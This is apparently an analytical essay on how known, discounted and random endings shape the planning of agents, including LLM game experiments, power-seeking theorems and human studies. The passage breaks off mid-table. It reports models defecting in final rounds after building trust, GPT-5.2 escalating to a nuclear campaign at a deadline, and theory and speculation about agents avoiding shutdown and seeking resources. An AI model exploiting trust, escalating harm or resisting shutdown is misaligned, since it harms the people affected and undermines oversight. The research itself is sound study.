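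Gemini 3 Pro clearly responded to the last round. Affonso compares its behavior to the reputation theory, in which a player builds trust and then exploits it. A simpler explanation is that the model worked out from its opponent's moves that the opponent was copying it, in which case defecting only at the end scores best. The nine most capable models, including Gemini 3 Pro, played only against scripted opponents, such as a program that always plays tit-for-tat. Against that program, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points in the standard game, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout. Because these models never played each other, the experiment cannot show whether two of them would defect from the start.

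For Claude Opus 4.6, the change between rounds 9 and 10 is more informative than the 57%. Its cooperation had already fallen by round 9, and in round 10 it cooperated in one more of its 72 games than in round 9. Affonso suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, and it mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But Affonso also accepts that the model may not have applied backward induction.

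In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. A player that simply placed a high value on the other's points would have kept cooperating with defectors. If it weights those points by *w* in the standard game, it gets 5*w* by cooperating with a defector and 1 + *w* by defecting, so any *w* above 1/4 favors cooperation. The model's behavior looks more like reciprocity. It may return cooperation on principle even when no rounds remain, or it may follow a tit-for-tat habit without considering that the game is ending.

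A one-round game against the same kind of opponent would help separate these explanations. A model that cooperates on principle should also cooperate in that game, while one that cooperates only because it overlooks the ending should cooperate less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation almost halved in round 10, so at least one model from the same developer responded to the ending.

Pooling the games also makes the final-round rates harder to interpret. One of the ten is a harvesting game in which everyone gets nothing if the total harvest exceeds 70 units, so some restraint in the last round can be entirely selfish. The most capable models faced each opponent only once in each game, which makes their individual rates imprecise.

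GPT-5 Nano comes closest to the theoretical prediction, but it may not have reasoned backward from the last round. A model that picked the better option in each round while ignoring all the others would produce the same results. Playing this way against a tit-for-tat opponent, GPT-5 Nano earns less than half the points it could have.

Results from older models are mixed. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round games. In one, three players decided whether to put 10 units into a shared pot, and the experimenters told them the number of rounds in advance. Even at the most generous setting, a contributor got back only about 9.7 of its own 10 units, so a selfish player would always keep the money. Huynh and colleagues report that the models moved toward defection at the end, unlike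 the Qwen 2.5 models in Teo's similar game.

### Language models with a shared stock

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) placed 540 agents in groups of four, with each group sharing a stock of materials. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. In each of eight periods, an agent could request up to 36 units. In one condition, the prompt described what the materials were for, but the requests had no lasting consequences. In another, each agent had its own reserve, which started at 50, grew with its requests and lost 20 units each period. An agent whose reserve reached zero was eliminated.

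Without lasting consequences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents requested 17.7 units more in the last period than their mid-game average, but only 6.0 units more with the reserve. Llama's increase fell from 9.2 units to 0.6, which was indistinguishable from zero. Downes and colleagues label these comparisons exploratory, and their margins of error do not account for similarities between agents in the same group.

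The jump shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took account of the last period and dropped a restraint that the story had encouraged. It isn't evidence of unravelling between agents whose choices affect one another, because the environment had no real conflict of interest, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge. Every agent received all it asked for, even when the stock was too low to cover the requests, so no agent's requests affected any other agent. An empty stock always refilled to 30 units, so the threatened collapse could never happen.

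The smaller jump with a reserve is also hard to explain by incentives. To survive all eight periods, an agent had to request at least 13.75 units per period on average. The reserve therefore gave agents a reason to request enough, but no reason to limit their requests in the last period. Downes and colleagues attribute the smaller jump to the reserve still constraining agents at the end. The agents may instead have focused on calculating how much they needed to survive and requested about that amount. This condition also added running feedback and the threat of removal, so the experiment does not show which change mattered. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with reserves ran out because they requested too little, even though requesting more would have harmed nobody.

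GovSim, a widely used simulation of a shared resource, does have a real conflict. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which five agents privately harvest from a pool of up to 100 units. The pool grows back to full size if they take half, but collapses if it falls below 5 units. The game runs for 120 rounds instead of the usual 12, with a fixed and known ending.

Selfish agents should empty this pool in round 1, by the same reasoning as for the shared grain store. The stock can at most double, so a unit left behind is worth at most 0.4 units to each of the five agents. Emptying the pool in round 1 would give each agent 20 units. If they instead took everything in the last round and half the pool in every earlier round, each would get 1,210.

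In the fishing scenario, agents using Yuan and colleagues' prompting method came close to this better outcome. They kept the pool full for almost the whole game and emptied it in the final rounds, more like a single owner than five competitors. The method encourages this by having each agent work out how the group should divide the task and then take its own part. All five agents also ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and so tended to reason alike.

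The result did not extend to the other settings. With two competing prompting methods, the fishery collapsed well before the end. Even with the successful method, half of the runs had collapsed by round 12 in the pasture scenario and by round 28 in the pollution scenario. The cause was usually a single bad round in which the agents divided up the whole pool instead of half of it. A researcher who saw only the empty pool might mistake this error for selfish reasoning about the ending.

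Some agents reasoned in a way that resembled unravelling, though not in response to the ending. When Yuan and colleagues prompted each agent to predict the others' actions, the agents predicted heavy harvesting and took that as a reason to harvest first. With the simplest of these prompts, the pool lasted for an average of 32% of the standard 12-round game, compared with 85% under Yuan and colleagues' own method.

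### Deadlines in simulated crises

A deadline can also change how a model treats an opponent when there is no shared stock. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from it. Payne scored the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, the threat of a strategic strike at 850 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline.

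Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its median peak on the scale rose from 175 to 900. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games, compared with all six without one.

One game resembles what the reputation theory predicts. GPT-5.2 had shown restraint against Gemini for 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, scored at 725. A rule that randomly made some actions more extreme then raised it to all-out war. The same rule caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out war, so the model never chose that outcome. It is uncertain whether GPT-5.2 had built its reputation in order to exploit it. It may have been restrained by default and escalated only when the deadline was about to turn a losing position into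 a final defeat.

The scenarios may explain part of the difference. Payne built the deadlines into particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival or a state fearing a first strike, which could encourage escalation even without a time limit. Payne acknowledges this but considers timing the better explanation, because each model behaved consistently across different stories. Running the same story with and without the deadline would test this directly. Deadlines also seem to affect play before the last turn, since half of the games with a deadline ended more than two turns before it.

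## How discounting sets the length of the future that counts

When an episode has a known last step, the number of steps left limits what an agent can gain by saving. Without that limit, many different plans may earn an infinite total reward, so the agent can't choose between them by comparing totals. Leike presents discounting as a technical fix that keeps the total finite by giving later rewards less weight. The weights also determine how far ahead the agent has reason to plan, so two agents in the same endless environment may accumulate very different amounts only because they discount differently.

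### Geometric discounting and the effective horizon

Under *geometric* discounting, the agent multiplies a reward that is *k* steps away by γᵏ. A reward of 1 at every step, starting now, is then worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ, the weights on all future rewards sum to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. An agent with γ at 0.9 therefore values an endless stream of equal rewards as highly as ten of those rewards without discounting.

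However, the first ten steps hold only about 65% of that agent's total weight. Leike defines an *effective horizon* as the smallest number of steps after which no more than a chosen fraction ε of the weight remains. With geometric discounting, this is the smallest *h* for which γʰ is at most ε. If ε is 5%, the effective horizon is 29 steps at γ = 0.9 and 299 steps at γ = 0.99. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) uses one half, which gives about 7 and 69 steps, so an effective horizon is hard to interpret without the fraction used to calculate it.

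In an endless episode, the machine's output of 1 unit per later step is worth γ/(1 − γ), or 9 units at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Since the machine costs 12 units, an agent should buy it only if γ is above 12/13, about 0.923. Below that, the machine is not worth buying however long the episode lasts. If the episode does end, at least 20 steps must follow the purchase to make it worthwhile at γ = 0.95, compared with 13 for an agent that does not discount. An agent's refusal to invest may therefore come from a short episode, heavy discounting or both.

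No single value of γ suits every task. Hutter notes that an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Discounting also limits how much information is worth gathering. When an agent must choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, the policy that maximizes discounted reward can settle permanently on the worse machine. Testing the other one means giving up reward now, and much of the benefit would come so late that it is heavily discounted.

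### The grain store without an end

Without a last step, backward induction has nowhere to start. But the agent always has the same endless future ahead of it, so its continuation value depends only on its stock:

V(W) = the maximum, over c from 0 to W, of u(c) + γ × V(g × (W − c)).

Under logarithmic reward, suppose that V(W) equals A × ln(W) plus a constant. Putting this into both sides gives A = 1 + γA, so A = 1/(1 − γ). Spending a little more now increases the present reward at the rate 1/c and reduces future reward at the rate γA/(W − c). These rates are equal when

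c = (1 − γ) × W.

The agent spends the same share of its stock at every step. As in the version with a known ending, this share does not depend on the growth factor *g*. Each step multiplies the stock by γg, so the stock grows only when γg is greater than 1. The table shows this for a stock that starts at 100 units, with *g* = 1.1.

| γ | Share spent | Change in stock per step | Stock after 50 steps |
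|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | −1% | 61 |
| 0.95 | 5% | +4.5% | 903 |
| 0.99 | 1% | +8.9% | 7,102 |

The agents in the top and bottom rows differ only in γ, although the bottom one may look like a hoarder. The stock grows whenever γ is above 1/g, which is about 0.909 here.

*Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (2024) gives a formula, for an economy run by successive generations, that connects this result to the one for a known ending. With *n* steps left, the agent spends the share

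(1 − γ)/(1 − γⁿ).

As γ approaches 1, this fraction approaches 1/*n*, the undiscounted rule. As *n* grows, it approaches 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the agent spends 15.4% of its grain with ten steps left and 10.05% with fifty. The discounted grain store has a turnpike, unlike the undiscounted one. Once the episode is much longer than the effective horizon, extra length hardly changes what the agent does at the start.

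The same formula covers the sown field, where the harvest is 10 times the square root of the amount sown. When the end is far away, the agent eats a share 1 − γ/2 of each harvest, which is 55% at γ = 0.9 and 50.5% at γ = 0.99. A tenfold increase in 1/(1 − γ) therefore changes the share by only 4.5 percentage points, because diminishing returns already limit how much grain is worth keeping. An environment more like the grain store is better for detecting how patient an agent is.

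### When waiting always pays

Under linear reward, a unit eaten now earns 1, and a unit saved and eaten *k* steps later earns (γg)ᵏ. If γg is below 1, the agent eats everything immediately. If γg equals 1, the timing doesn't matter. If γg is above 1, waiting always earns more. With *g* at 1.1 and γ at 0.99, for example, eating at step 100 beats eating at step 99, and eating at step 101 beats both. There is then no best plan, and an agent that keeps waiting for the larger reward never eats and earns nothing.

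Discounting fails here because the rewards grow faster than the weights shrink. Leike avoids the problem by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Together with finite sets of actions and observations, this guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Logarithmic reward also has no upper limit, but when the stock grows exponentially, its logarithm grows only linearly with time, so any γ below 1 keeps the discounted sum finite.

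Economists met the same difficulty in planning national growth. Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, found that when the discount rate is too low, postponing the benefits of earlier sacrifices a little longer always increases total utility. In his model, which added up utility per person, zero was the lowest rate with an optimal path. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, considers a population that grows by 3% a year and weights each generation's utility by its size. The discount rate must then be at least 3% a year for an optimal path to exist. Population growth increases the weight of later rewards much as *g* increases the amount of grain.

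A planner might try to avoid the problem by setting a last date. Koopmans considers one who does not discount and plans for a single century. The plan concentrates consumption near the end of the century while the capital stock runs down, which he calls "irrational and arbitrary". The undiscounted agent in the linear grain store does the same when *g* is above 1. It saves everything for the last step, so when it consumes the grain depends only on the last date chosen.

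An agent that does not discount can postpone its reward forever, even when rewards have an upper limit. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that can earn *l* days of holiday by first working √l days in a row. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1 and each day of work gives 0. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off. If it alternated two days of work with four of holiday, it would get only about 73 days off. The longer its life, the longer it should work before stopping. If its life has no end and it keeps extending the work period in this way, it works forever and gets no reward, which is the worst possible result.

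A discount factor below 1 prevents this, because a holiday far enough away loses more through discounting than it gains in length. Hutter objected that every such remedy introduces a time scale that someone has to choose. A fixed lifetime has the same problem, and designers often don't know the lifetime in advance, since how long people run a system depends on how well it performs. Geometric discounting is naturally justified if the agent survives each step with probability γ, but otherwise the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is as arbitrary as a fixed end date. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of time scale would matter little as long as the horizon was long enough, or would be central to planning in any AI system.

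Discounting can even change when an episode ends. In another of Koopmans's models, a population lives on a fixed stock of an essential resource and dies out when the stock is gone. Without discounting, the best plan gives everyone who lives the same amount, well above the minimum for survival. With discounting, earlier people receive more and the stock runs out sooner. So when an agent's spending determines how long it lasts, its discounting may be part of the reason its future is short.

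### Horizons that shrink, stay fixed or grow

An alternative to geometric discounting is *power* discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls as a power of the step number. For example, Hutter's 2006 paper gives the reward at step *k* a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). At step 10, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 10 steps, and at step 100 it lies in the next 100. The agent therefore looks further ahead as it ages, and nobody has to choose a time scale. Hutter suggests that people may be similar, since a person aged *k* rarely plans for much more than the next *k* years.

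These weights are attached to fixed dates, so the agent never changes its mind about how much step 500 matters compared with step 501. Other schemes base the weight on the delay from the present. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, a reward *d* steps away might have a weight of 1/(1 + d). The first step of delay then halves a reward's value, but going from a delay of 10 to a delay of 11 reduces it by only about 8%. Psychologists and economists have argued that people discount in roughly this way, minding a one-day delay more if it starts today than if it starts a year from now.

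The grain store shows how this leads an agent to abandon its own plans. With 100 units, no growth, logarithmic reward and ten steps, the hyperbolic agent spends 34 units at the first step and plans to spend 17 at the second. When the second step arrives, the agent reweighs the remaining nine steps and spends 23, although nothing unexpected has happened in the environment. The second step is now the present, which carries extra weight. This does not happen under geometric discounting, because each additional step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion.

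| Weights | Effective horizon as the agent ages | Can plans reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal up to a fixed last step | Shrinks | No |
| Geometric | Stays fixed | No |
| Power, counted from the start | Grows in proportion to age | No |
| Equal over the next *h* steps | Stays fixed | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, counted from now | Has no finite value in an endless episode | Yes |

An agent that always plans over only the next *h* steps, as chess programs commonly do, can postpone a reward forever. Hutter gives a simple example. The agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth (*k* − 1)/*k* if claimed at step *k*. An agent that considers only the current step and the next one always finds that the prize will be worth slightly more at the next step, so it plans to wait. It makes the same plan at every step and never claims the prize.

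Such an agent can be hard to tell apart from a geometric discounter. In the endless grain store with logarithmic reward, an agent that always plans over ten steps and a geometric discounter with γ at 0.9 both spend a tenth of their stock each time. Both also value the machine's output at 9 units and refuse to buy the machine. They behave differently when reward is linear and *g* is 1.1. The geometric agent eats everything immediately, while the other always intends to eat everything nine steps from now and never does. An experimenter can also compare an agent's stated plan with what it later does. If the agent departs from the plan without having learned anything new, it is probably not a consistent geometric discounter, though a planning error could have the same effect.

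### What the power-seeking theorems say about patience

In the formal theory of power-seeking, Turner and colleagues' measure of power also depends on γ, giving the next state's reward a weight of 1 − γ and all later rewards together a weight of γ. An impatient agent therefore gains power mainly from having many choices at the next step, while a patient one gains it mainly from having many choices about where to end up.

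Suppose there are two rooms, a lobby and a corridor, and the reward for each place is an independent random number between 0 and 1. From the lobby, the agent picks one of four places to visit for a single step, then goes to one fixed place forever. From the corridor, it must pass through one fixed place, then picks one of four places to stay in forever. On average, the best of four places gives a reward of 0.8, and a fixed place gives 0.5.

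| | Power at γ = 0.1 | Power at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Corridor | 0.53 | 0.77 |

The ranking reverses at γ = 0.5, where the two rooms have equal power.

Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold at every discount factor, but they require an exact symmetry that few environments have. In their two-branch example, the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller. If we take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favor the larger branch as favor the smaller.

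The theorems for γ = 1 apply more widely. They concern agents that maximize average reward over an endless run and so ignore temporary rewards. For most reward functions, in the same sense of "most", these agents end up in parts of the environment with more states to stay in or more cycles to repeat. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so agents avoid it under most reward functions.

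These results describe where an agent ends up, but not how it gets there. As Hutter noted in 2003, changing a finite number of steps doesn't affect an average over infinitely many. An agent could waste its first million steps and still be optimal by this standard. The theorems for γ = 1 therefore predict very little about an experiment that lasts 50 or 500 steps.

Agents with γ slightly below 1 are more realistic, but the theory for them is incomplete. Turner and colleagues prove that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly gains power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave to future work a proof that such actions also tend to be optimal, and they only conjecture that optimal policies near γ = 1 accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment. A machine that costs 12 units is worth buying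 when γ is above 0.923, but one that costs 1,000 requires γ to be above 0.999.

Thorstad raises three objections to using these theorems as evidence that AI systems will take power from people. First, the theorems mainly support the claim that agents would avoid shutdown, which is much weaker than the claim that an agent would seek enough resources to disempower humanity. Second, an agent might keep its options open without seeking that many resources. Third, removing people could itself close off options.

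His next objection supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states in which the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it, at any discount factor. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and treat them as one, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what the agent would do.

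Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about a particular agent from facts about reassigned rewards, because the agent acts on the rewards it actually has. This seems right, and it explains why Dreamland is a problem for the theorems, which treat all reassignments alike even though training does not produce them with equal probability. Making the agent more patient would not answer any of the three objections. However, the objections do not affect the grain store calculations, because those start from a known reward function and a known γ. For a particular experiment, a direct calculation of this kind is a better guide than a theorem about most reward functions.

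### The discount factor in training and the trained model's own patience

Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning often choose a value of γ as part of the training objective. This value determines how much credit an action receives for later rewards, and so which behavior training strengthens. The trained model may produce that behavior for many different reasons, so γ is not a reliable measure of the agent's own attitude to time.

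Suppose that developers train a model in the grain store with linear reward, *g* at 1.1 and γ at 0.9. The best policy is to eat everything at once, as it would be at any γ below 0.909. A model that gives no weight to the future therefore performs perfectly in training, as does one that has merely learned to eat whatever it finds. Training gives the developers no evidence about whether they have produced one of these or a model that discounts at 0.9. If they then raise *g* to 1.5, the model that discounts at 0.9 starts to save, and the other two do not.

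Thorstad cites a case where this matters. Researchers trained an agent to harvest trees in places where trees were plentiful, and it learned to chop them down as quickly as possible. In new environments it destroyed the forest. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent cared little about the future. Where trees are plentiful, fast chopping can be the best policy for a patient agent too, so the agent may never have had a reason to learn restraint.

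A model might also end up discounting the future less than its training objective does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical future in which agents trained only to complete tasks come to value survival and resources for their own sake, because these helped them succeed in training. Such a goal need not be discounted by γ. As an extreme example, Carlsmith imagines a coin collector that is trained on ten-minute episodes but ends up wanting coins over all time.

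The value of γ used in training is still some evidence of how patient the model is. If the model's own patience leads it to choose actions that score badly under γ, training tends to correct it, at least in situations like those it meets in training. The evidence is stronger when different levels of patience would earn different scores in those situations. For example, to score well when trained at γ = 0.9 across grain stores with many growth rates, a model would have to eat at once when *g* is below about 1.11 and wait when it is above.

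Experimenters can use the same threshold to estimate the discount factor an agent acts on. They give the agent a two-step grain store with linear reward and gradually raise the growth factor *g* until the agent begins to save. If it begins at *g* = 1.25, it is acting as if γ were 0.8, whatever value its developers used. The known ending does not affect the estimate, because the agent only has to compare one unit now with *g* units at the last step. Experimenters can similarly offer a language model choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, though its answers may not match how it acts over a long run.

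## Random and hidden endings as a remedy

A known last step gives a lone agent reason to run down its stock and can destroy restraint among several agents. Experimenters who want to avoid these effects can remove the known last step in two ways. Under *random termination*, chance decides after each step whether the episode continues, usually by a rule the experimenters announce. Under a *hidden ending*, they fix the last step but don't tell the agent which one it is. An announced random ending gives the agent a definite problem to solve. Under a hidden ending, the agent acts on its own guess about when the episode will end, and the experimenter can't observe that guess.

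### Why a chance of stopping works like a discount factor

Suppose that after every step the episode continues with the same probability δ, whatever the agent has done. The agent reaches the next step with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and a step *k* steps away with probability δᵏ. It receives the reward r(k) only if the episode gets that far, so this reward adds δᵏ × r(k) to its expected total:

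expected total = r(0) + δ × r(1) + δ² × r(2) + …

If an episode continues with probability δ after each step, an agent that doesn't discount has the same expected total reward for any plan as an agent in an endless episode with discount factor δ. Both agents rank plans in the same order, so they make the same choices. If every reward is 1, the total is the expected number of steps, 1/(1 − δ), counting the present one. If the agent facing a random ending also discounts by a factor of γ per step, it gives a reward *k* steps away a weight of (γδ)ᵏ.

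Economists apply the same reasoning to human lives. Menahem Yaari showed in 1965 that a consumer who may die at any time has reason to discount later consumption, because the risk of death adds to any ordinary impatience.

The equivalence fails if the agent can affect the chance of stopping, or if leftover resources earn something when the episode stops. It also assumes that the agent cares only about its average total. As Noussair and Matheny point out in *An experimental study of decisions in dynamic optimization problems* (2000), a risk-averse agent would spend faster than the equivalence predicts, accepting a lower average total to make its totals more even across short and long episodes.

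Backward induction starts from a known last step, at which the agent has no future to save for. An episode with a constant probability δ of continuing after each step has no such step. If δ is 0.95, the agent always expects 20 more steps, including the present one, however many it has already survived. Its continuation value therefore depends on its stock but not on the step number, just as it would for a discounting agent in an endless episode.

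The same change removes the starting point for unravelling in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1 and defecting against a cooperator pays 5. Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A player expects 3/(1 − δ) points from cooperating throughout. Defecting now earns 5 points, followed by 1 point in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperation is at least as good if

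δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at every δ, so a random ending makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Two episodes with the same expected length

A grain-store episode that lasts exactly 20 steps and one that continues after each step with probability δ = 0.95 have the same expected length. Under logarithmic reward, the agent in either episode spends a share of its stock equal to 1 divided by the expected number of steps left, counting the present one. This is because it divides its grain, after allowing for growth, in proportion to the chance of reaching each step. The present step has a chance of 1, and the chances add up to the expected number of steps left.

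Both agents therefore spend 5% at the first step, but their plans differ after that. The table shows both plans for a store that starts with 100 units and has a growth factor *g* of 1.1. The random-ending figures for each step assume the episode reaches that step.

| Step | Share spent, 20 known steps | Stock, 20 known steps | Share spent, δ = 0.95 | Stock, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100 | 5% | 100 |
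| 10 | 9.1% | 130 | 5% | 149 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 114 | 5% | 185 |
| 20 | 100% | 31 | 5% | 231 |

The agent with the random ending always leaves some grain uneaten, on average about 49 of its 100 units even without growth. It makes the best choice at every step, but a researcher who looked only at the leftovers might call it a hoarder. The share it spends is better evidence of how it plans than the amount left over. Final stocks also depend heavily on luck, because half of these episodes stop within 14 steps and about one in 22 lasts more than 60.

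The machine is worth buying if δ is above about 0.923, the same threshold as for a discounting agent. This corresponds to an expected length of more than 13 steps. At δ = 0.95, buying at the first step gains 7 units on average, the same as in an episode with 20 known steps. With the known ending, the gain shrinks by 1 unit at each step and disappears after step 7. With the random ending, it is still 7 units at step 50, so a late purchase is no longer a sign of poor planning. About 46% of buyers will still lose reward because the episode stops too soon, and researchers should not count those purchases as mistakes.

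Under linear reward, the random ending can make matters worse. With δ at 0.95 and *g* at 1.1, the agent postpones eating indefinitely, as a patient discounter does. But this episode is certain to end eventually, and the agent will then have eaten none of its grain. If it had known that the episode would last 20 steps, it would have eaten about six times its starting stock at the last step.

### Random endings with a known maximum

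The *hazard rate* of an ending is the chance that the episode stops after the present step, given that it has lasted this long. A constant δ gives a constant hazard rate of 1 − δ. Many random endings don't have a constant hazard rate. For example, the rate varies if an experimenter announces that an episode will last between 7 and 15 steps, with each length equally likely.

| Step | Chance of stopping after it | Expected steps left | Share of grain spent |
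|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 11 | 9.1% |
| 7 | 11.1% | 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 3.5 | 28.6% |
| 14 | 50% | 1.5 | 66.7% |
| 15 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The hazard rises from 1/9 at step 7 to 1 at step 15, and the agent runs down its store much as it would before a known ending. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation again unravels completely. Both players defect in round 15 if they reach it. Round 14 has an even chance of being followed by another round, but both players would defect in round 15 anyway, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 14. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Backward induction works as long as the players know the last possible round, even if the game will probably stop sooner.

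For a lone agent, a distant limit on the number of steps barely changes the best choice. With δ at 0.95 and a limit of 100 steps, the best first-step share in the grain store is 5.03% instead of 5%. With several agents, having a limit seems to be a problem for every experiment, because no laboratory can keep a game going forever. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, report this objection from Reinhard Selten, who devised the chain-store example, and two colleagues. On this view, participants can still reason backward because they know that the experiment must end.

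Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), accepts that participants may doubt the experimenter's ability to keep the game going, but argues that raising the announced continuation probability δ should still lengthen the future they expect. Such doubt also seems insufficient for players to reason backward together, because they would need a shared belief about a particular round that the game cannot pass, and knowing that it must stop someday does not give them one.

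*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) reports an experiment that created this situation. In each pair, one player received a signal giving the true number of rounds, and the other received a signal giving five fewer. Both players knew that the game would end, and both knew that the other knew, but they had no common knowledge of when. Cooperating until the second-last round is then an equilibrium, as is defecting throughout, and many players did cooperate.

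### When the agent has to guess

An experimenter might announce that the ending is random without giving δ. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that uncertainty about a constant hazard can produce hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, the agent considers every value of δ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its chance of reaching a step *d* steps away is the average of δᵈ over all these values, which is

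1/(1 + d).

This is the hyperbolic weight from the earlier example of an agent that abandons its own plans. It falls steeply at first because the episode may well be very short. It falls more slowly later because a reward 50 steps away matters only if δ is high, and then one more step of delay barely reduces its value.

However, an agent that learns from its own survival doesn't abandon its plans. Each step it survives makes a high δ more likely. It puts the chance of reaching the next step at 1/2 at the start, 10/11 after surviving 9 steps, and 50/51 after 49. It becomes more patient as the episode goes on, so it may save more, while an agent approaching a known ending saves less. Its plans would reverse only if it forgot how long it had survived and went back to its original guess.

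Leaving δ unstated can therefore change the agent's incentive to accumulate resources. For the agent in this example, the machine's expected output is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit because there is a small chance that the episode is extremely long. The agent should therefore buy the machine at any price. An agent whose guesses excluded values of δ close to 1 would put a finite value on the machine and might refuse it.

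When the ending is fixed but hidden, even more depends on the agent's own beliefs about when it will come. Dal Bó objects that the experimenter can't control what participants believe about the length of such a game. When several people play, each is also unsure what the others believe.

An agent with memory can learn a hidden ending if it stays the same across episodes. Suppose the agent plays ten episodes that all stop at step 15. In the first, it might reasonably buy the machine at step 5. By the eleventh, it has good reason to treat step 15 as the last, and the machine is then worth buying only at steps 1 and 2. An observer might mistake this change for a loss of interest in investing. Drawing a new length for every episode prevents this, but the agent can still learn a length that is drawn at random once and then reused.

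### How experimenters build random endings

The political scientist Robert Axelrod faced this problem in his computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. In his first tournament, entrants knew that each game would last 200 moves. For the second, he gave every game a 0.346% chance of stopping after each move, which made the median length 200. He then drew five lengths, which ranged from 63 to 308 moves, and used the same five for every pair of programs. Reusing them was harmless because the entrants had already written their programs.

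Laboratory experimenters often roll a die in front of the participants after each round to decide whether the game continues. When δ is low, many games stop after one or two rounds and yield little data. *Block random termination* avoids this by having participants play a block of, say, ten rounds without learning whether the game has already stopped. The experimenter then reveals whether it stopped and, if so, when. Only the rounds up to that point count toward payment. If the game has not stopped, participants play another block. A choice in round 8 affects payment only if the game was still running in round 8, so the incentives are the same as with a die roll after each round, and the experimenter gets at least ten rounds of choices from every game.

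Another common design guarantees a minimum length and draws the ending by chance after that. This makes games easier to compare, but the chance of ending is no longer the same at every step. Suppose an agent with logarithmic reward spends from a grain store, and the episode lasts at least 22 steps, then continues with probability 5/6 after each one. The agent expects 27 steps at the start and 6 from step 22 onward, so it should raise the share it spends from 3.7% to 16.7% by step 22 and keep it there. If the continuation probability is 1/6, the ending is almost known in advance, and the share should rise from 4.5% to 83.3%.

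### How people respond to random endings

Dal Bó's experiment compared known and random endings directly. It involved 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner in each game. In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after every round, which gave a δ of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the others, the students knew that each game would last one, two or four rounds, matching the expected lengths of the random games. Across all rounds, they cooperated 37.6% of the time with δ at 3/4 and 21.4% of the time with four known rounds. These are the percentages for each of the first four rounds, after the students had played three practice-like early games:

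| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, δ = 3/4 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Four known rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |

In the fourth round, which they knew was the last, the students cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. The difference in round 1 suggests that they also took the ending into account from the start. They had not simply overestimated how long random games would last, since 92.7% of people in a separate test of such estimates gave the correct length or a shorter one.

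The students also cooperated more when the expected future was long enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a δ of about 0.54 under the first and 0.45 under the second. With δ at 1/2, both players cooperated in 3.2% of rounds under the first set, where mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium, and in 18.8% under the second, where it was. Knowing that the game might continue would not by itself explain this difference, because δ was the same in both cases.

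These patterns grew stronger with experience. In games with one known round, cooperation fell from 27% in the first game to 7% in the tenth. With δ at 3/4, it rose from about 28% in the second and third games to between 42% and 54% in the last three. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports an experiment in which each participant played between 23 and 77 games. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell to low levels with experience.

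Normann and Wallace found much weaker effects among people who played the repeated game only once. Their 80 participants formed ten pairs in each of four conditions. The table shows cooperation over the first 22 rounds.

| What participants knew about the ending | Cooperation |
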